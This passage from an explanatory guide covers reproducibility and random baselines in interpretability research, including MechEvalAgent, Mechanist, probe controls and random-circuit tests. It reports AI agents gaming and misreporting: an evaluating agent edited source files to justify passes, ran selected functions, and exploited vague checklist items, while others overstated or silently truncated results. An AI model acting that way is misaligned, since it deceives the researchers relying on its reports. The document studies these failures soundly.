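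The fourth step is to compare the numbers, starting with the earliest one in the analysis. For IOI, this is the full model's logit difference, 3.56. If the reproduced value differs, the problem is in the model, tokenizer, prompts or metric, and debugging the patching code won't help. If it matches, the next things to compare are the scores of individual heads, then the list of selected heads, and finally the circuit's faithfulness.

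The last step is to reimplement the analysis from its description without looking at the reported result. Someone who knows the answer should be 87% will keep looking for bugs if they get 70%, but stop if they get 86%. A colleague can remove the results from the methods section before passing it on. The organisers of ReproNLP, a series of shared tasks in which research groups repeated each other's evaluations, had similar rules. Groups repeating the same experiment could not discuss it with each other, and sent questions to a coordinator instead of the original authors.

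A case from Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, shows what reimplementation can add. They had asked an AI agent to work out how a language model completes acronyms such as "CEO", a question that an earlier paper had already answered. The agent found a circuit and reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of its quality. A second agent followed the written instructions without access to the report and got 0.72, and the same discrepancy appeared in all three of its evaluation runs. The reason turned out to be one line of code. The first agent had computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples and had not mentioned this, while the second used the whole dataset. Running the original code again would presumably have given 0.66 every time, and the problem would have stayed hidden. (The mistake was the agent's and has no bearing on the earlier paper.)

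### Deciding whether two results agree

In *QRA++*, Belz (2025) argues that a verdict of "reproduced" or "not reproduced" discards too much information, because authors choose their own criteria and often don't state them. She proposes measuring the degree of agreement instead, with a different measure for each kind of result. The examples in the table apply her scheme to interpretability.

| Kind of result | Example | Measure of agreement |
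| --- | --- | --- |
| A single number | The faithfulness of a circuit | Coefficient of variation, CV* |
| A set of related numbers | The effect of patching each of 144 heads | Correlation between the two sets |
| Labels | The class of each head, or the concept for each feature | Fleiss's κ or Krippendorff's α, which correct for chance agreement |
| Comparisons | Which of several methods finds the most faithful circuit | Share of pairs that come out in the same order |

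A circuit is a set of components, so it does not fit neatly into any of the four rows. The natural measure for comparing two circuits is the Jaccard index, which is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union. If two circuits of 26 heads share 24, their union contains 28 heads, so their index is 24 / 28 = 0.86.

For single numbers, the coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Belz adds corrections because most comparisons involve only two to four scores, and then multiplies by 100:

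CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|

Here n is the number of scores, m is their mean, and s* is their corrected standard deviation, which is the ordinary sample standard deviation divided by a constant that depends on n (about 0.798 for two scores). A CV* of 0 means the scores are identical.

In the acronym case, the scores are 0.66 and 0.72 and their mean is 0.69. The sample standard deviation is 0.0424, so s* is 0.0424 / 0.798 = 0.0532. This gives CV* = 100 × 1.125 × 0.0532 / 0.69 = 8.67. With only two scores, CV* is always almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their mean, so the formula is only useful with three or more.

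Based on past results, Belz suggests that CV* values below about 12 are good for human ratings and values below about 1 are good for automatic metrics. The correlation is an automatic metric, so 8.67 is poor by that standard, but the guide value of 1 assumes that both teams score exactly the same outputs under the same conditions. The essay-grading program is a fairer comparison, because teams had to run it again, not just rescore its output. In four experiments with the same test data and seed, the average CV* over eleven versions of the program was 8.7, which Belz considers worse than it should be. With different data and seeds, the average was 14.9.

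CV* also depends on where the scale starts. Belz says that scores should be shifted so that the lowest possible value is 0, since otherwise the same ratings would give a different CV* on a scale from 1 to 7 than on a scale from 0 to 6. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, so the rule turns 0.66 and 0.72 into 1.66 and 1.72, and CV* drops from 8.67 to 3.54 even though the experiment is the same. The rule is hard to defend here, because a correlation of 0 already has a clear meaning. It can't be applied to a logit difference, which has no lowest possible value. Faithfulness scores can also be close to 0, where a small difference produces a large CV*. Scores of 0.02 and 0.04 both mean that the circuit explains almost nothing, yet their CV* is 66. For interpretability results, it is safer to report the raw scores and their difference alongside CV*.

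Two scores also give little information about how much a third would differ. From one pair of human evaluations, Belz estimated a standard deviation of 0.583, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.75 to 3.92 that includes impossible negative values. She recommends at least three measurements.

The measures can give conflicting results. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight repeats of six experiments in which people rated or compared texts. On its scale, a CV* of up to about 10 is good for such evaluations, 10 to 30 is medium and anything higher is poor. In one experiment, the average ratings of three sets of questions about children's stories fell from 4.71, 4.08 and 4.95 to 3.85, 3.14 and 4.38. The average CV* was 25.85, which is medium, but the order of the sets stayed the same. In another experiment,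 two groups repeated a comparison of two summarisation systems. The group whose scores were closer to the original (CV* of 23.25, against 43.46) reversed the order of the systems, while the other group put the same system first as the original had.

The measure that matters depends on the claim. If a paper claims that a circuit keeps 87% of a model's performance, a re-run has to match that value. If it claims that Name Movers matter more than any other heads, a re-run in which all effects are a third smaller would still support the claim.

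When a repeat contradicted the original, the ReproNLP organisers had language models do the same rating task to see which result their ratings matched. Belz and colleagues warn that the study whose result differs from the other two isn't necessarily worse, because it may have had unusual raters. A third implementation could serve the same purpose when two analyses of a circuit conflict. The ReproNLP results are also useful to researchers who ask people to label features. Evaluations with more raters and with three or fewer possible answers tended to be easier to reproduce, and the two least reproducible evaluations by far asked people to count things.

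ReproNLP dealt almost entirely with human ratings, and the 2025 edition was probably its last. Other researchers have applied the same measures to automatic scores in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) and *RecourseBench* (2026). *RecourseBench* tests methods that tell people how to get a different decision from an automated system, and it combines CV* with a separate check of whether each method's qualitative claims hold.

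### MechEvalAgent

All this takes time that reviewers rarely have. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that reads an interpretability study, runs its code and fills in a checklist. It uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and records each step in a notebook. They tried it on 30 research outputs of three kinds:

- Ten replications by an AI agent, which received the goal and hypothesis of an established study, such as the one on IOI, and had to plan and run the experiments.
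- Ten answers by an AI agent to open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm or why it struggles to produce a given number of words.
- Ten repositories by human researchers, including the code for a well-known study of where GPT models store facts.

So two thirds of the material came from AI agents, and the overall failure rates describe this mixture and not the published literature.

The checklist has 23 yes-or-no items in three parts.

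| Part | What the items ask |
| --- | --- |
| Coherence | Do the conclusions match the recorded results? Does the code carry out the plan? Are the effects large enough to matter? Do the authors justify their choices and report uncertainty? Did the agent follow its instructions? |
| Reproducibility | Does each block of code run, compute the right thing and serve the goal without repeating another block? Can someone else restore the environment? Are repeated results stable, within 5% of the originals and consistent with the same conclusions? |
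| Generalisability | Does the finding hold for at least one example on a new model, and for at least one new input? Does a new method work on a similar task? |

One agent repeats the experiments using the plan and the code, but it doesn't see the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. A different agent then compares the new results with the report. Bai and colleagues ran the whole evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed all three times.

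Over 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. The reproducibility failures include minor problems, such as redundant code and crashes that the author fixed in the next block. Such crashes were common in the AI-generated work. A failure in any one of the three runs was enough to count. The 90% figure doesn't measure how many of the findings were wrong.

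The most common coherence problem was a lack of error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests, which affected all 20 AI-generated outputs and four of the ten human-written repositories. Some AI-generated conclusions also clearly contradicted the results. In the IOI replication, the agent wrote that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. The agent's answer to another question relied on a circuit whose removal did less damage than removing random components.

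The human-written repositories had different problems, mostly missing or incomplete files. One accompanied a paper on making a model forget a concept. The paper reports experiments with probes and tests of whether attacks can bring the concept back, but in January 2026 the repository lacked both the code for training the probes and the attack scripts. Outsiders would have to write that code themselves to repeat this part of the evidence. Another repository, for a study of how models keep track of what characters believe, had a less serious problem. Its notebook would not open because the file lacked its closing brackets, which are trivial to add.

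Three human experts worked through the same checklist, which included re-running the code and testing whether findings generalised, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and found 51 that the experts had missed, mainly in the parts that require running code. The acronym discrepancy was one of the 51. In another case, the experts criticised an agent for switching to a different model without justification, but MechEvalAgent found that the code switched only when the first model failed to load.

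The 20 problems that only humans found tended to require understanding what a number was supposed to mean. For example, an agent studying how models handle several languages reported a score of +0.13 for one neuron as if it described the whole task. An expert noticed that the score came from the translation part alone.

The experts and MechEvalAgent agreed on 86.4% of items for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. These figures are not corrected for chance. MechEvalAgent passed about three quarters of all items, and two judges who each passed three quarters at random would agree about 63% of the time. Agreement above 80% is clearly better than chance, but by less than the raw figures suggest. Agreement was lowest, at 30–40%, on whether code was redundant, which is more a question of coding style than of science.

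Running the code made a large difference. Bai and colleagues also tested a version that read only the final report and one that saw all the files but could not run the code. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, and both versions marked far too many items as failing. An AI reviewer that only reads a paper could therefore do harm by raising problems that don't exist, as well as by missing real ones.

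The experts took 2.2 hours on average to check each output, ranging from 1 hour for the replications to 3.35 hours for the human-written repositories. MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for AI-generated work and about an hour for the repositories. Even the experts' checks were short compared with the time it takes to do an interpretability study, so time alone is a weak reason not to check one.

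In the evaluation of MechEvalAgent, only one expert reviewed each output, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed. All three experts had co-written the paper. They also rated whether MechEvalAgent's reasons were sound, with an average above 4.7 out of 5, so the evidence for the 51 extra problems is largely the developers' own opinion. The number also depends on the method of counting. An appendix gives averages per output that would add up to about 137 problems found only by MechEvalAgent.

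In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues responded with stricter prompts, version control and limits on file access, which they say nearly solved the problem. They also saw the agent run selected functions when it was supposed to run the exact code, and exploit vague checklist items to avoid a negative verdict. Anyone who uses such an agent should give it a read-only copy and compare the files afterwards, because a pass from an agent that has repaired the code is not evidence that the original code works.

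### Replicating from the claim alone

MechEvalAgent starts from the authors' own plan and code. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) set AI agents the harder task of testing a paper's central claim without access to the paper or its repository, so each system had to choose the data, method and controls itself. The claims came from 16 recent papers on nine topics, including emotion, reasoning, safety and multilingual models. *Mechanist* calls the results reproductions, but in the terms used here they are replications.

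They compared their own system, Mechanist, with Claude Code and AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research. Mechanist divides the work between agents that propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify results and revise, and it has a library of 32 interpretability methods with code and instructions. Three human experts and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, scored all 48 replications on the same four dimensions.

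| Dimension | Mechanist's score from the human experts |
| --- | --- |
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Experimental design | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% |

These scores were roughly 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code's and 31% to 38% higher than AI Scientist's. The experts also ranked Mechanist first in all nine topics. Its lead over Claude Code was largest in multimodal analysis (90.3% to 65.8%), followed by safety (67.4% to 48.2%).

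The human experts and both model judges ranked Mechanist first overall. Replications that scored higher with one judge also tended to score higher with each of the others, though some judges were stricter. The model judges' scores differed less between systems than the experts' did, and by the model judges' scores Mechanist led in only five of the nine topics. Wang, Fang and colleagues suggest that the experts were better at spotting subtle errors in method. That is plausible, but the experts might also have preferred Mechanist's style of work, and the scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

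AI Scientist and Claude Code failed for different reasons. AI Scientist used up its budget on missing software, unusual dataset layouts and wrong file paths, and often finished with little more than a minimal script. Claude Code handled these problems but chose weaker methods. One steering experiment called for a particular technique for finding the steering direction, and Claude Code substituted a more common one. It also used a fixed steering strength, whereas Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data. Either of Claude Code's choices could make a true claim look false.

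The scores rate how well each system did the research, so a score of 87% does not mean that 87% of the claims held up. A careful replication that contradicts the paper can still score well if it explains the difference plausibly. This is a sensible way to compare systems, but it does not give a replication rate for the 16 papers. It also slightly favours agreement, since only a system that gets a different result has to explain it. Mechanist's developers chose the papers and designed the scoring, so an independent group would need to repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the size of Mechanist's lead.

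### Why agreement with a published explanation can mislead

A natural way to judge such agents is to check whether they reach the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this for six published circuits and then examined what the scores meant. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the components in a circuit and had to find out what each one does. It could patch activations, see which tokens a head attends to, convert a component's output into predicted words, and write its own prompts to test an idea. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Another model, GPT-5, then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions.

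The agent did fairly well, but so did a much simpler system, in which the same model read a fixed set of experimental results and explained the component in one go. Perhaps the agent's own experiments added little. They may also have produced better-tested explanations without raising its score, because the scoring covered only the final answer.

The published answer may be doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the head accurately would lose marks under the scoring rules. Haklay and colleagues found similar problems with a large group of heads in a circuit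 for tracking which object is in which box.

Memorisation is a more basic problem. When Haklay and colleagues prompted Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed specific heads by layer and number and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. Claude's prior knowledge would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and it still got some heads wrong. Imperfect answers therefore don't prove that a model worked them out for itself.

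To see how far the agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with a scrambled version of the same results. The agent's accuracy fell sharply once the scrambled part made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was using the evidence to some extent. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because enough of the real pattern was still visible.

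A model can also guess well without having memorised anything. Claude did not report knowing the published circuit for the box-tracking task, but it proposed a similar algorithm from a description of the task alone. A simple task has few plausible solutions, and researchers have repeatedly described the same few kinds of attention head.

These problems also affect the other two evaluations. MechEvalAgent's test set includes AI replications of the IOI and acronym studies, whose circuits are both among the six here. Bai and colleagues suspect that memory explains why an agent declared strong support for a circuit that had failed. Hiding the report from an agent, or the paper in Mechanist's case, does not remove what the underlying model learned in training. Mechanist also draws on a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies, so a strict test would have to exclude the target papers from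 it too.

A simple precaution is to test what the model can recall about a finding before giving it any tools. If it can already state the result, its agreement is weak evidence. A specific disagreement that others can trace to the code, like the 0.72 in the acronym case, is much stronger evidence because the model would not have produced it from memory.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured the effect of swapping every pair of heads in a circuit, then checked whether swaps within an agent's groups changed the output less than swaps between groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups for IOI in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. For this circuit, groups that scored higher also tended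 to match the published ones better, but in Pythia-160M there was almost no such relationship. The test measures only whether a group's members are interchangeable, not whether the group's description is right, and Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

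## Comparing a result with random and trivial baselines

A result can reproduce exactly and still be no evidence about what a model has learned. Suppose a probe predicts some property with 80% accuracy every time it is run. If it also reaches 80% on a network with random weights, the model's training doesn't explain the accuracy. Repeating the original analysis can't reveal this, so researchers also have to run it on something that lacks what they are looking for.

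### The dead salmon

The best-known example comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then looked for changes in signal in 8,064 voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan. Sixteen were significant at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

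With that many tests, you would expect about eight false positives from noise alone. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels were significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25. Anyone who repeated the uncorrected analysis on the same data would have found the same 16 voxels. Skipping the correction was common at the time. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues reported that only 60% to 75% of 2008 papers in five journals had corrected for multiple tests.

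*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, and it lists examples for most of the field's methods. Saliency maps can still look sensible after the model's weights are randomised. Probes recover linguistic information from random networks, sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in them, and circuit searches and causal abstraction can produce explanations of them.

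Méloux and colleagues also made their own dead salmon example, using a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The correlations were weak, and the team expects that a correction for multiple tests would remove them. But the probe's accuracy really is above chance, so it should be compared with results from other random networks rather than with guessing.

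Each of the usual controls deals with a different innocent explanation of a good score.

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it can rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | Repeats the analysis on the same architecture with random weights | The result comes from the input or the architecture |
| Shuffled labels | Retrains the probe with the labels in random order | The procedure finds a pattern in anything |
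| Control task | Gives each word a random label that never changes | The probe is powerful enough to memorise the answers |
| Text-only classifier | Trains on word counts in place of activations | Surface wording is enough to predict the label |
| Random circuits | Scores random circuits of the same size | Any circuit of that size would do as well |
| Prompting, fine-tuning or a random direction | Tries to change the behaviour without the steering vector | The behaviour is easy to change by any means |

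### Untrained networks

To test a result against untrained networks, Méloux and colleagues randomise the model's weights B times and repeat the whole analysis each time. If k of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The comparison covered three probing experiments, with 100 random networks in each. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. At every layer of the trained model, the probes did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on the random networks. Random networks can do well here because their activations still carry the identity of the words, and the words of a film review reveal a lot about its sentiment.

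In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The third used Pythia-160M, whose activations for place names partly predict where the places are. Méloux and colleagues kept the trained token embeddings, the input vectors for each token, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average location and 1 is perfect. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The trained layers therefore add spatial information, but most of what the probe uses was already in the embeddings.

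Even an untrained network has real structure. Similar inputs often produce similar activations, so a probe that succeeds on those activations has found something that is there. Méloux and colleagues agree, and they warn against concluding that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of it is available from the words themselves. A non-zero score on a random network therefore does not refute a method, but it is the baseline, and only the difference between it and the trained network's score can count as evidence of learning.

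The meaning of a difference between a trained model and a randomised one depends on which weights are randomised. Randomising everything tests whether training mattered at all, and randomising everything except the embeddings tests what the trained later layers add. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, or use a checkpoint from early in training.

### Sparse autoencoders and random weights

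In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of those models. As a negative control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

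A language model described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, based on texts that activated them. It then used each description to judge which highlighted tokens had actually activated the feature. In the largest model, its judgements were about as accurate for the randomised networks as for the trained one, and only the noise control fell to near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smallest models.

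The features themselves differed. Those from randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer depth, while those from later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as would be expected if they represented something more abstract. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared the features of a randomised Pythia-70M with those of the trained model and found little similarity. A feature that fires on the word "however" is easy to describe, so a high average score shows that the descriptions fit but shows little about whether the features depend on training. Heap and colleagues claim only that these scores can't show that autoencoders succeed on trained models, not that autoencoders fail on them.

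In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. Working mainly with the model Gemma-2-2B, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder gives each feature its direction. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

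They report that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predict a feature's activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. But much of this seems to be due to the soft-frozen version, which is not very random. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction learned from data. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves a lot of room for learning.

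The fully frozen versions did worse on most measures. In one comparison, they explained 58% and 60% of the variance in the activations, while the trained autoencoder explained 85%. Those scores are still high for autoencoders that are half random, which supports the main point that a decent score is weak evidence.

Their experiment on artificial data is harder to dismiss because the true features are known. They generated activations from 3,200 features they had defined, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

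### Controls for probes

The simplest control for a probe is to retrain it on shuffled labels. If it still beats chance, something is wrong with the procedure, such as testing on examples that were also in the training set. A full shuffle can be too easy to beat, though, when a trivial feature of the input predicts the label.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter shuffled-label control. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from the model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To account for this, the control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between activations and success. All 50 probes in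 the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance.

Control tasks help identify probes that are too powerful. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task *selectivity*.

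A small neural network used as a probe got 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the control results show that the neural network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising.

Selectivity can also correct a misleading comparison with an untrained network. The linear probe was almost equally accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) and on an untrained network (96.3%), but it was much more selective on ELMo, at 31.4 points against 20.6. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network rely on word identity, while those on ELMo's second layer use something the model has learned. Comparing accuracies can barely reveal this difference when the baseline is already near the maximum.

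Control tasks assume that activations can't contain the answers to a random task, so any success must come from what the probe itself learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its probe scored 74.48% on a control task of random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Activations do encode the identity of the word, which alone determines the random tag. Selectivity is therefore best used to compare probes on the same activations, and no particular value separates good probes from bad ones.

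### Probes and the wording of the text

Many recent probes are meant to detect more interesting properties than parts of speech, such as whether a prompt is harmful or a response is sycophantic. The usual worry is that they are picking up on telltale words. BlackboxNLP's 2026 reproducibility challenge, which invites participants to test published results against stronger trivial baselines, cites Boxo and colleagues (2025), who concluded that linear probes rely on evidence in the text.

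A probe's result should be compared with that of a simple classifier trained on the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studies probes for unsafe prompts, sets a good standard. It trains four text classifiers on the same data splits as the probe. One uses single words, one uses single words and adjacent pairs, one uses short sequences of characters, and one uses only the length of the prompt. The probe has to beat the best of the four, which was the one based on characters.

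Simple text classifiers often perform almost as well as probes. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a classifier that counts words and word pairs detected malicious prompts with an accuracy of 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95, which is competitive with the probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used a word-count classifier to detect sycophantic responses from Gemma-3-12B, and its AUC was only 0.01–0.03 below the probe's. For Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 0.03–0.08, which is better evidence that the probe uses more than the wording.

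Word-count baselines don't always do well. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried several word-based classifiers, and even the best was significantly worse than the probe. Both were trained on synthetic conversations and tested on separate evaluation datasets. This may explain the clear gap, since words that predict the label in one dataset are less likely to predict it in another.

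If a probe matches the accuracy of a text classifier, that does not prove it relies on the same words. All the information in the activations comes from the text, and two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways. A better test is to change the wording or format of the text while keeping the property that the probe is meant to detect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or is in ordinary use. When ordinary requests were written in the format of a benchmark, the standard probes labelled over 94% of them as tests at every layer, because they had learned to recognise the format. A probe trained on paired prompts did learn to distinguish testing from ordinary use, so the activations did contain that information.

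### Random circuits

A faithfulness score for a circuit also needs something to compare it with. Suppose someone reports a circuit of 26 heads. We draw 1,000 random circuits of the same size and score them on the same prompts, and 30 of them do at least as well as the reported one. Then

p = (1 + 30) / (1 + 1000) = 31 / 1001 ≈ 0.03

We add one to both numbers because the reported circuit counts as a draw too. If it were another random circuit, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001, and would be in the top 31 about 3% of the time. The smallest possible p is therefore 1/1001, which we would get if no random circuit had matched the reported one. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the circuit has a 3% chance of being wrong.

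Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used a slightly different test on four circuits from the literature. They drew 100 random circuits and tested whether the published circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of all random circuits. To pass at the 5% level, it has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. They built the random circuits from complete paths through the model, because a random set of connections may not link the input to the output.

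The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even those with 90% of the model's connections. The same was true of a circuit in GPT-2 small for completing a date range with a later year. Two circuits from toy models beat random circuits with 30% of the connections. These are good results, but a random circuit that omits a tenth of the model's connections will probably omit something the task needs.

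Beating random circuits is a weak test, as the rest of the study shows. Shi and colleagues also set three strict tests: the circuit should perform as well as the full model, removing it should completely eliminate the ability, and it should contain no unnecessary connections. The IOI circuit failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections, and about half of those in the date circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

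They also compared the damage from removing each circuit with that from removing random circuits. For IOI, removing the published circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, which should not happen if damage measures importance. This occurred when they replaced activations with those from counterfactual prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit. The same caution applies when researchers remove random sets of equal size to compare effects across tasks.

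### Correcting for a search

The p-value of 0.03 is valid only if the researcher tested one circuit. If they tried 12 and reported the best, the chance that at least one of 12 unrelated random circuits would do this well is 1 − (1 − 0.031)¹², or about 31%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 12 tests, p has to be below 0.05 / 12 ≈ 0.004, so the circuit no longer passes.

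Searches in interpretability are usually much larger. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 5% level should give about seven false positives if no head matters. The Bonferroni threshold for 144 tests is about 0.00035. With B random draws, p can't be smaller than 1 / (B + 1), so reaching that threshold takes at least 2,879 draws. The correction is also too strict when tests are correlated, as they are for neighbouring voxels in a brain and probably for neighbouring layers in a model. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the findings, is less strict. It suits a long list of candidate heads better than a single main claim.

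Repeating the search on each random network is often simpler. If the researcher probed 12 layers and reported the best result, they should probe all 12 layers of each random network and keep the best result from each. Comparing the best results accounts for a search of any size, and 20 random networks are enough to reach p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048. This only works if the researcher can write the search down as a procedure, which is difficult if it involved looking at plots and following hunches.

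Comparison with a random baseline would also help with sparse autoencoders. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests, the best single feature for a concept predicted it with 70% accuracy, both in a trained autoencoder and in one whose directions were entirely random. Each autoencoder had 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary this large, some features will match a concept by chance.

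Bennett and colleagues treat selecting and testing on the same data as a separate error. If a researcher picks heads because they have large effects on certain prompts, their effects on those prompts will be exaggerated, and correcting for the number of tests will not fix that. The random-circuit test has this weakness when the reported circuit comes from an automated search, because the search picked connections that score well on the prompts and the random circuits were not selected that way. Scoring both the reported circuit and the random ones on new prompts makes the comparison fair.

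### Baselines for steering

To show that a steering vector is a useful way to change a model's behaviour, researchers need to compare it with a prompt that asks for the behaviour, or with fine-tuning on the examples that produced the vector. If a prompt makes the model just as polite with no loss of quality, the vector isn't needed for that purpose, though it may still be informative about the model.

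The other claim is that this particular direction matters. To test this, the researcher should add random vectors of the same length, because any large disturbance may change what a model writes. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random directions in an editing test, which aimed to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Trained autoencoders scored about 0.72–0.74, and autoencoders with random directions scored 0.57–0.62. The procedure learned which of the many random directions to use, and this selection was apparently enough to produce much of the effect.

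A method that only matches a baseline can still be useful in combination with it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compared its probes with prompted and fine-tuned language models, and found that many combinations of a probe and a baseline did better than either alone.

### Several explanations can pass

Méloux and colleagues regard random baselines as a minimum. Their larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error,

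L(e) = average over questions q of D(the model's answer to q, the answer e predicts)

where D is the chosen measure of error. Circuit faithfulness fits this scheme, with circuits as the allowed explanations and the output after ablation as the question. So does probe accuracy.

Several explanations may tie for the lowest error. In a small example from Méloux and colleagues, a network has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two parts, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either part is 1. Setting B to zero doesn't change the output, because A still carries the input, so the circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. So are the circuit containing only B and the circuit containing both. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the last one but leaves A and B tied. All three would beat a random baseline, and more data would not separate them.

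A different experiment distinguishes the candidate circuits. If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both. GPT-2 small's Backup Name Movers are similarly redundant, but in a network that size nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. Until someone finds those interventions, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit.

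Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the field's improvements so far, such as less powerful probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that people introduced one at a time. This is their answer to researchers who would say that the field needs better methods and not more statistics. Researchers who would judge an explanation by its usefulness also need a baseline. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. That seems reasonable as long as an exploratory paper doesn't present its hypotheses as findings.

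## Measuring how much a result changes with data and settings

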